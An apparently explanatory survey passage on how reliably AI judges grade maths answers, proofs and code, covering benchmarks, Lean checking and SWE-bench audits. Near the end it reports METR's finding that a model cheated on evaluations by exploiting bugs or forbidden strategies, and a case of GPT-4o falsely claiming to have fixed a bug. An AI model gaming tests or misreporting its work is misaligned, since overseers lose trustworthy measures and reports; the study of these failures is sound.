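In mathematics, too, judges are less accurate on harder problems. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two solutions to a problem, without a reference answer, and asked whether both were right, only the first, only the second, or neither. Llama 3.1 70B judged the solutions correctly for 90% of primary-school word problems, 74% of multiple-choice algebra and reasoning problems, and 61% of competition problems. All the judges were least accurate when both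 solutions were wrong.

This shows that hard problems are hard to judge, but it doesn't show that better solvers make better judges. Qwen 2.5 72B, the strongest solver among the eight models, ranked third as a judge on all three sets of problems, behind Llama and the smaller Qwen 2.5 14B. So judging depends on more than the ability to solve the problems, even without an answer key.

Judges may rely partly on how a solution is written. When one solution was right and the other wrong, they tended to choose the one from the model that was better overall. When the weaker model was right, their accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suspected that stronger models write more convincingly, and found that a simple statistical program could predict between 70% and 75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone. They take this as a sign that judges decide largely without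 following the reasoning. That goes further than the evidence, because if good solutions tend to be well written, even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the writing. The low accuracy when the weaker model was right is better evidence, because in those cases style would favor the wrong solution.

### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

These findings seem to conflict with the generation-verification gap, the common observation that models recognise correct outputs more reliably than they produce them. In 2023, West and colleagues used the name "Generative AI Paradox" for the reverse idea, that models may create things they don't understand. In Stephan and colleagues' summary, generating a solution can be easier for a model than analysing one, while people often find analysis easier. GPT-4 appeared to fit this pattern in Zheng and colleagues' tests,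 where it solved sums correctly and then endorsed wrong answers to them.

Stephan and colleagues also compared two ways to use a third model when a developer has two candidate solutions. The developer can ask the model which solution is right, or ask it to solve the problem itself and then take the majority answer. On average, judging did no better than the majority vote for any of the large models they examined.

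The evidence suggests that recognising a fact is easier for a model than supplying it. Davidson and colleagues found that their models learned to confirm invented facts before they could supply them. After further training on unrelated material, the models' ability to supply these facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. The team also questioned GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither state the figure nor tell a true one from a false one. With more coverage, they could tell true from false but not state the figure, and with more still they could do both.

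A judge can sometimes grade an answer it couldn't have produced. The apparent conflict with *No Free Labels* comes from the different kinds of question involved. A model may have seen a basketball score in training and might recognise it when it appears again. The $7,875 lease expense was calculated for an invented business, so the model can't recall it from training.

### Stating a rule and applying it

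A judge may also know a rule and still apply it badly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise one. They call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S is a keystone if the only interpretation a human might hold that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself, and S contains no more than it needs for this to hold.

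The definition depends on how humans misunderstand things. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it can pass every question in S and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and recognises when asked that the word doesn't rhyme.

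"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it was asked to classify examples of it, produce one on request, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misclassified about 28% of the examples. The paper gives the classification failure rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing, which is wrong half the time.

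Classifying an example is very close to what a judge does when it applies a criterion. These models could already state the definition, so adding it to their prompt probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, though the experiment didn't test that. Removing the criteria may have made so little difference to Lin's judges partly because models that can apply a criterion often know it already, and reading it may not help the models that can't.

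One objection is that giving a single definition is too easy a test, and that we wouldn't credit a pupil with understanding the quadratic formula until she had used it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. Another objection is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers' reply to this is weaker, because it relies on examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people, so it is hard to tell a strange misunderstanding from an ordinary slip, such as miscounting the syllables in a haiku.

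They also asked models to grade their own work. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate conversation judged whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2% (again converted from a scale where 1 means guessing). In a broader version of the test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them, and graded the answers. One model was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" and then marked that answer wrong.

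Across all models, about 31% of the grades in this broader test differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding because the test doesn't detect when a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer. That reasoning assumes that every contradiction comes from a misunderstanding, but some could come from badly worded questions or careless slips.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for a judge in use today. Reasoning models were already more consistent, but they could still misuse concepts. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in about 2% of cases but failed more than half of the editing tasks on concepts it had defined correctly. A good explanation of a criterion is therefore weak evidence that a judge can apply it, so developers should test the judge by having it classify fresh examples.

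## Mathematical proofs

Proofs allow a direct comparison between mechanical checking and grading by a reader. The proof assistant Lean can check a formal proof without understanding it, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a person or an AI judge to read it. Grading prose proofs has turned out to be hard even for judges with a reference proof and a marking scheme.

### How Lean checks a proof

At the centre of Lean is a fairly small program called the kernel, which does the checking. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

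```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any two propositions, p and q, and supposes that h is a proof of "p and q" (the symbol ∧ means "and"). The claim, "q and p", comes after the last colon of that line. The second line is the proof. The kernel works through it from the inside out, keeping track of what each piece proves:

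1. `h` proves p ∧ q, because the statement supposes so.
2. `h.right` applies a rule that turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of b. Here b is q, so this piece proves q.
3. `h.left` applies the matching rule for the first half, so it proves p.
4. `And.intro` takes a proof of a and a proof of b and makes a proof of "a and b". It has received a proof of q and then a proof of p, so the result proves q ∧ p.
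5. The kernel compares this result with the claim. They are the same, so it accepts the proof.

If the writer had put `h.left` before `h.right`, step 4 would have given p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected the proof because the claim is q ∧ p. A reader can see that the two are equivalent, but the kernel accepts this only when someone supplies the steps that prove it.

Longer proofs work the same way. The kernel can also replace a term with its definition and calculate, so it confirms that 2 + 2 = 4 by working out both sides. Mathematicians rarely write every step themselves. They use tactics, programs that fill in missing steps, and a language model can write proofs too. These tools don't need to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from. Users only have to trust the kernel and any axioms the writer has added, which Lean can list.

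The kernel's checks, like the work of Turing's clerk, don't depend on what the symbols mean. In the example, p and q could be statements about prime numbers or the weather. The kernel can't discover or explain a proof, so it lacks most of what understanding means in the behavioural sense, but it is far more reliable than any AI judge.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel takes the statement as it finds it. Suppose somebody wants to know whether every whole number is the sum of two squares. The answer is no, because no two squares add up to 3. But a careless translation into formal language might come out as:

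for every n there are a and b such that (a and b are squares) → a + b = n

The arrow means "if … then", and the writer should have used "and". With the arrow, we can choose 2 for both a and b. Since 2 isn't a square, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole sentence true for every n. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of it, but a hasty reader might think Lean had confirmed a false theorem about squares.

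The Stanford researcher Brando Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues from this gap that developers are using AI judges for the wrong job. People want AI judges for proofs because nobody can audit a long argument line by line, but the kernel can check every step once the argument is formal. Unlike a panel of AI judges that share a weakness, it can't be persuaded to accept a mistake. He thinks translating the theorem faithfully is harder than finding a formal proof of the translated theorem. A judge is then needed only to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant. No program can settle that by fixed rules, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in prose.

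*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for judges of prose proofs, built with more than 1,000 hours of expert grading. Miranda praises the care that went into it but thinks it measures a skill that developers will soon stop needing.

One problem in the benchmark illustrates his point well. It concerns permutations, the possible orders of the numbers from 1 to n. A descent is a place where the next number is smaller, and an alternating permutation goes up and down in turn. The problem asks for a proof that the number of alternating permutations equals an alternating sum: the number of permutations with no descents, minus the number with one, plus the number with two, and so on. But for n = 2, one permutation has no descents (1, 2) and one has a single descent (2, 1), so the sum is 0, although alternating permutations do exist. For n = 3 the sum is 1 − 4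 + 1 = −2, and a count can't be negative. The grading rubrics use a corrected version without noting the change, in which the sum is zero when n is even and its sign is corrected when n is odd. A faithful Lean translation of the printed problem would have been impossible to prove.

Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean but gave two reasons against it. A model may prove a formal statement that is similar to the intended one but weaker, and noticing the difference takes an expert. Models also struggled to write Lean proofs at this level, so the benchmark would have measured skill at Lean programming. In giving the first reason, they concede Miranda's point about statements, but they also show that his proposal would still need expert labour. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, expects people to go on grading most proofs in prose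 until formal methods cover the breadth of research mathematics.

A more basic objection is that Lean can verify a theorem without verifying the pupil's argument for it. This happens when a pupil hands in a faulty prose proof and a model then finds a correct formal proof of the same theorem. To grade the argument through Lean, somebody would have to translate the pupil's own steps without correcting their faults. Miranda's proposal therefore suits a developer who wants true theorems, but it is less useful to an examiner, or to anyone who wants to know whether a model's written explanation can be trusted.

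How soon the proposal becomes practical depends on how well AI systems can translate statements into formal language and how well they can prove the formal statements. On translation, Miranda points to VeriBench, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can write a formal theorem covering everything it ought to cover. In June 2026 he summarized the results as showing that agents mostly could not. On proving, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared models on problems from a university mathematics competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83% of the problems in the paper's sample, while the best ordinary formal prover solved less than 19% of the full set. A more elaborate system, Seed-Prover, had reached 50%. These figures date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what provers can do now, so Miranda may well be right that proving has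 become the easier of the two tasks.

### Experts and AI judges on university proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 problems from ten university subjects, including analysis, algorithms and graph theory, and had five models write proofs. They recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training and matched them to problems in their own fields. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements. They gave marks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof needed 0.9 to pass, which allowed one oversight, such as an unexplained step, but no errors. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

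The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It disagreed with the experts on about 21% of all the proofs, passing 39.6% of those they failed and failing 12.3% of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts best overall but still passed 38% of the proofs they failed.

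Some of this leniency is mild. A proof with a single small, isolated mistake gets 0.75 and fails, so a judge that takes the mistake for an oversight passes a "flawed" proof that is nearly right. The procedure may also have held some judges back, because they had to return a mark before writing any reasons, and reasoning first was what helped the small Qwen judges most on reasoning tasks. However, in versions where judges could write an analysis, they often identified a substantial mistake but gave it less weight than an expert would, either passing the proof anyway or marking it too generously.

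The judges' errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, Grok 4's was 0.15 lower, perhaps because the judge marked proofs down for omitting standard steps that experts don't need written out. The inflated marks in combinatorics may reflect the many bad proofs that the models wrote in that subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with all of the differential equations problems. A judge that was equally lenient in every subject would inflate marks most where bad proofs were most common, so the combinatorics result doesn't show that AI judges are especially bad at that subject.

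Gonzalez and colleagues also suspected that dense mathematical notation raises the marks some judges give. Notation density did correlate with the marks from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, but the correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, so density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in each model's marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such correlation.

### Two rubrics for the same proof

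Each problem had two rubrics, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and the experts revised. The expert rubric requires a proof to be sound by the standards of a specialist, who can take well-known results for granted. The course-specific rubric requires a proof that a student on the course could have written, and penalises proofs that use advanced theorems without deriving them.

One of the problems concerns a network of n points in which any set of n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, where α is a positive constant. The task is to prove that, given any series of sets that each contain at least (1 − α)n points, a path can visit the sets in order, one point from each. If n = 100 and α = 0.1, any 50 points have at least 60 neighbours, and each set contains at least 90 points. If at least 50 points of one set are reachable, those points have at least 60 neighbours, and at least 60 + 90 − 100 =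 50 of these lie in the next set. The same argument then applies to each later set.

The assumption concerns sets of exactly 50 points, but there may be more than 50 reachable points, so the proof should first choose 50 of them, a step that is easy to miss. Under the expert rubric, a proof that skips this step gets 0.75 and fails, unless the writer states the missing fact elsewhere or "clearly intends this step", in which case it gets 0.9 and passes. So even with a page of detailed mathematical criteria, whether a proof passes can depend on what the judge thinks the writer intended.

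Changing the rubric had little effect on how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched the experts' marks. With the expert rubric, the correlation was 0.69 and the average difference was 0.13. With the course-specific rubric, they were 0.67 and 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that the judge model's own standard of correctness largely overrides its instructions.

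The experiment doesn't establish that. The experts graded only with the expert rubric, so a judge that correctly applied the other rubric should have diverged from their marks, by an unknown amount. For the network problem, both rubrics also require the same argument and differ mainly on advanced tools, so a judge that followed them correctly would give most proofs the same mark under both. The average marks for all five solvers did fall slightly under the stricter rubric (from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs). A fair test would need experts to grade with both rubrics.

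### Are AI judges as good as people?

Dekoninck and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges. Their corpus contains 5,062 proofs that models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or in the last stages of selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

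0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% for the human verdicts, so even a perfect judge would agree with only about 95% of them. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and taking the majority of five attempts raised this to 90.8%. On the same assumptions, GPT-5's single attempts were right about 94% of the time. The researchers' claim that it judges as well as a person is therefore reasonable for this collection of proofs.

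But a judge can do well on this collection without following the proofs. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) built two crude graders to show this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. One was a small neural network that saw only a numerical summary of each problem and proof. It was right 75.3% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The other accepted a proof only if the text contained a row of three dashes and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". It was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. This rule worked because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separate their sections with dashes.

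Dekoninck and colleagues report that only 36% of the test proofs are correct. If so, a grader that rejected every proof would score 64%, which makes the dashes rule less impressive. Mahdavi and colleagues list a lower baseline, 53.2%. GPT-5 did much better than either the dashes rule or rejecting every proof, so these shortcuts can't account for its whole score. But a judge could reach much of that score using clues that would disappear if different models wrote the proofs.

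Three of the four models in this comparison were also least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own. One likely reason is that a model that treats a false step as valid when writing a proof will do the same when judging it.

Mahdavi and colleagues then had GPT-5 check proofs for two harder problems, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). GPT-OSS, a weaker model, had attempted each problem 24 times. All 48 proofs had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. The paper gives its accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because every proof GPT-5 accepted was wrong. With so few proofs, its true rate of accepting wrong proofs of this kind could be from about 7% to 27%. If the rate is 15%, as observed, and correct proofs are as rare as in the earlier example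 of 1,000 proofs, most of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed the problem. Later models may do better, but the result shows that a judge can match people on a mixed collection and still be unreliable on problems that hardly anyone solves.

### Why a reference proof helps less than an answer key

Official answers made a great difference in the Taiwanese examinations and the finance questions, but reference proofs have usually made much less. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges the official solution, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.7 points. The largest gain was 4.7 points, for one of the weaker models. The researchers consider the changes too small to be significant.

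Mahdavi and colleagues tested a judge, a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters, with and without help: the right answer for numerical problems, and a problem-specific rubric for proofs. Of the solutions it accepted to numerical problems, 60% had the right answer without help and 92% with it. Of the proofs it accepted, 23% were correct without a rubric and 24% with one. We should expect this if the judge is mostly matching solutions to a reference. Matching works for a final number, but a correct proof may differ from the reference, and a wrong one may follow it closely until the step where it fails.

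General instructions about how strict to be had a larger effect. With one prompt, the judge accepted almost every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt from a system designed for olympiad problems, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Training on human verdicts improved its judgement of proofs by a similar amount, but barely improved its ability to avoid solutions with a wrong final answer. Style is less help on that second test because each problem has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the training mainly taught the judge to reject proofs that look incomplete.

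In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published a test that removes many stylistic clues, in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They started from correct solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025. For each new version, they chose a target mark and damaged parts of the proof that the marking scheme rewards, for instance by leaving out a justification or misusing a lemma. Damaging a fundamental step also reduced the marks for later steps. This produced 48 flawed solutions, all made by people. Two experts marked them from 0 to 7, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

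In the main comparison, no AI judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, a minimum sometimes recommended for automated scoring in education, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best judge reached 0.53. On average, the extra material raised weighted kappa by 0.06 when each judge took the most common of 16 marks. Two of the smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed with the experts less when they had the material, whereas the smallest Qwen judge in the previous section gained nothing from a standard. The researchers found that small models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

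To grade a flawed solution, a judge has to tell errors from harmless changes in wording, then work out which later steps each error undermines. This may be why scores were surprisingly low even though each flawed solution was an altered version of a correct one, and a judge with the original could compare the two. A marking scheme allocates points to the parts of a proof, but it doesn't cover the consequences of every possible mistake. With only 48 solutions, small differences between judges mean little, but many models scored so far below the experts that chance is an unlikely explanation.

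Some of the shortfall came from the way the researchers asked for a mark. They also tried a procedure where the model writes a defence of each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly scores how fair the defences are, concentrating on the most promising. With the same reference and marking scheme, this raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview from about 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B from at most 0.41 to 0.57. The best of the four models tested this way, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stayed at 0.66. So a judge may be able to apply a standard but still apply it badly when it has to name a mark outright.

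Developers can also divide the question "is this proof valid?" into narrower ones. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used one judge for the final answer and four others that each looked for a single fault: arguing from a few examples, leaving a logical gap, relying on an approximation, or miscalculating. A solution had to satisfy all five. On solutions that people had labelled, the judge for logical gaps was right 96% of the time and the one for miscalculation only 71%. Oddly, the most mechanical check was the weakest, though an ordinary calculating program could take it over most easily. The list can't cover every fault, so a proof that failed in some other way could satisfy all five judges.

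### Do cheap judges match expensive ones?

In August 2026, Grayzel reported a result that seems to conflict with the olympiad study. He asked judges to mark AI-written proofs of olympiad problems, giving them a reference solution and a general grading rubric but no marking scheme for the particular problem. He counted marks of 6 or 7 out of 7 as a pass and compared the judges' verdicts with those of human experts on 200 proofs.

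| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Kappa | Rank correlation with human marks | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Rejecting everything | 71.5% | 0 | – | $0 |

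The two best cheap judges were no worse than the expensive ones, within a margin of five percentage points. The ranking among the top judges means little. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, and it fell behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full set of 1,000 proofs. A cheap judge can also match an expensive one and still be unreliable. Human experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three cheap judges passed.

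The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Grayzel compared cheap judges with expensive ones, whereas Ospanov and colleagues compared AI judges with experts. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did much better than a more expensive model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in the olympiad study. Both found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash tends to mark too low. So neither study gives much reason to pay for the more expensive judge, at least for a simple pass or fail.

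The studies still give different impressions of how good the judges are, probably partly because of the marking scale. Suppose experts give four proofs 0, 3, 5 and 7, and a judge gives them 3, 0, 0 and 7. The judge agrees with every pass and fail, so its ordinary kappa is 1, but its weighted kappa on the marks is only 0.35. Pass/fail grading ignores whether a judge mixes up the marks of failed proofs, which are the majority in Grayzel's data. His results fit this explanation, since the expensive judges ranked the proofs better, and he recommends them when the exact mark matters. However, his judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, which limited how well they could rank proofs that deserved a mark in between.

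The type of proof may also matter. A model's failed attempt can contain obvious errors, while the olympiad study's solutions were sound except where somebody had deliberately damaged them, which would make them harder to grade on any scale. GPT-5's seven mistakes show that model-written proofs can also mislead a judge, but those mistakes came from two exceptionally hard problems.

The task seems to matter most when the judge has no reference. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than the best models. He suggests that a reference saves the judge work, which agrees with the evidence from examinations. But this comparison is between two studies that used different proofs, and when Dekoninck and colleagues added a reference for the same proofs, most judges hardly changed.

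Of these explanations, the marking scale has the most direct support. It would be easy to test further by converting the olympiad study's marks to pass or fail and checking whether its judges then perform as well as Grayzel's. If they still did badly, the deliberately damaged proofs would be the more likely cause.

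## Computer code

Programmers can check a program by running it and seeing whether it gives the right output. A test suite automates this by applying fixed rules, as Lean's kernel does. But a test suite tries only the cases that somebody thought to include, while Lean accepts a theorem only if the proof covers every case.

### What a test suite checks

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns a position where the largest number stands, counting from 0. One model writes this in Python:

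```
def where_largest(numbers):
    best, place = 0, 0
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if n > best:
            best, place = n, i
    return place
```

The function goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far (`best`) and its position (`place`). Another model writes the same function with two changes. It starts with `best` equal to the first number in the list, and it updates whenever `n >= best`. The programmer's suite has four tests:

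| List | Expected answer | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 8, 5] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [4] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 2, 9] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [6, 1, 6] | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first function is wrong even though it passes every test. Its `best` starts at 0, so no negative number can replace it. Given [−5, −2, −7], it returns position 0 instead of 1, the position of −2. The second function is correct for every non-empty list, but it fails the last test. The largest number in [6, 1, 6] appears at both ends, and the programmer asked only for "a position", so 0 and 2 are equally good answers.

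The programmer can easily repair both faults by adding a list of negative numbers and replacing the fixed answers with a check that nothing in the list is larger than the number at the returned position. Running the new tests takes no more understanding than running the old ones, but writing them required the programmer to realise that ties have two right answers and that negative numbers might cause trouble. The new suite still tests only the lists it contains. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts unit tests, which check specific values, with formal specifications, which describe what a program should do for all valid inputs.

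The same thing happens in real projects. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 212 model-written changes to open-source software, which found that a high pass rate didn't guarantee correct code. In some cases the model had changed nothing. GPT-4o once returned the code unchanged with a confident statement that it had fixed the bug. Unchanged code will pass any test that only checks whether the old features still work.

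### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programmers, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and must write a fix. It doesn't see the tests used to judge the fix. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote the tests to check their own fix for the bug.

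OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 82 (59.4%) were flawed. It describes the 82 in one place as having tests that reject correct solutions, and in another as having faults in the tests, the problem description or both. In 49 of the 82, the tests required specific implementation details, and in another 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

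One problem required a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests began by importing a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer had created but the description didn't mention. A model's correct solution would crash before the first test ran if it had no function of that name. In another problem, the original repair fixed three bugs. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

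The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were those most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 problems with faulty tests make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection also made it hard to find tests that accept wrong programs. Such tests make a problem easier, so the problems that have them would mostly be among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

Three experts had already reviewed each of the 500 problems in 2024 to remove unfair tests. Evidently it is hard to tell from reading a test which correct programs it will reject.

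A faulty test can also change what a pass means. The projects are public, and OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The tests ran as intended, but that pass is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

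In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

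This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. Perhaps the agents were worse at noticing missing tests, which takes some idea of what a complete suite would contain. But the engineers also tended to give a task several labels, so the difference may only reflect how the two groups labelled tasks.

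The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the model must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests, memorization or lucky guesses could explain that.

OpenAI conducted both audits, and a developer has a reason to blame the tests when its models fail. But OpenAI had helped create the first benchmark and had recommended the second, so it was also criticising its own judgement.

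### Passing the tests without doing the task

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a model that tried to get round its tests. METR was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task rules out. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

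| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts gives such a wide interval because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

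Counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring how much work the model can be trusted to do, but less clearly right for measuring its ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. The 11.3-hour figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. A better test suite would close some loopholes, but deciding whether an attempt followed the spirit of the task, and not just the letter of its rules, requires looking at how the model worked and knowing something about the task's purpose.

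OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Judging code without running it

Running a program safely requires a separate environment with the right software installed. Setting these up for thousands of projects is a lot of work, so a developer may want an AI judge to read the code instead. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. In most pairs, one program had passed every test and the other had failed at least one. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct program without running either. Guessing would score 50%.

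Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 82.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 59.1%. Three models trained specifically as judges, two of them with 70 billion parameters, scored 56% or 57%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that does reason first, scored 65.6%, so working through the code helped more than training in judging did.

In one part of the benchmark, the judges chose between two tests for the same problem, each giving an input and its expected output. They were shown no program, so they had to work out the correct outputs themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right test 79.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 54.1%, little better than guessing. These results give little reason to expect that a cheap judge will catch faulty tests, although stronger models have appeared since.

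The judges also responded to things that don't affect what a program does. Switching the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14%, depending on the judge. Deleting the comments from the code lowered average accuracy by one point and slightly raised Claude 4 Sonnet's, a smaller effect than Jiang and colleagues suggest by calling the decline significant.

The judges' accuracy depended more on which model had written the programs. Across twelve judges, average accuracy was 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges were reacting to coding style or formatting. A stronger model may also make mistakes that are harder to see. The two sets also contained different problems, because each could include only problems that its model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

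Choosing between two programs is also easier than judging whether a single program works, which is what most developers need to know. When the judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, they gave both programs in a pair the same score about half the time.

Judges do better when they can read the tests. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted with 93.0% accuracy whether changes to a project would pass its tests. It could explore the project's code and had to follow a structured form of reasoning. Accuracy was between 80% and 87% when the judge had to answer in a single call, without exploring. But a judge that has the tests only has to predict their results, not decide what the program should do. Some of the judge's errors came from assuming what a function did instead of tracing it through, a mistake that executing the code would avoid.

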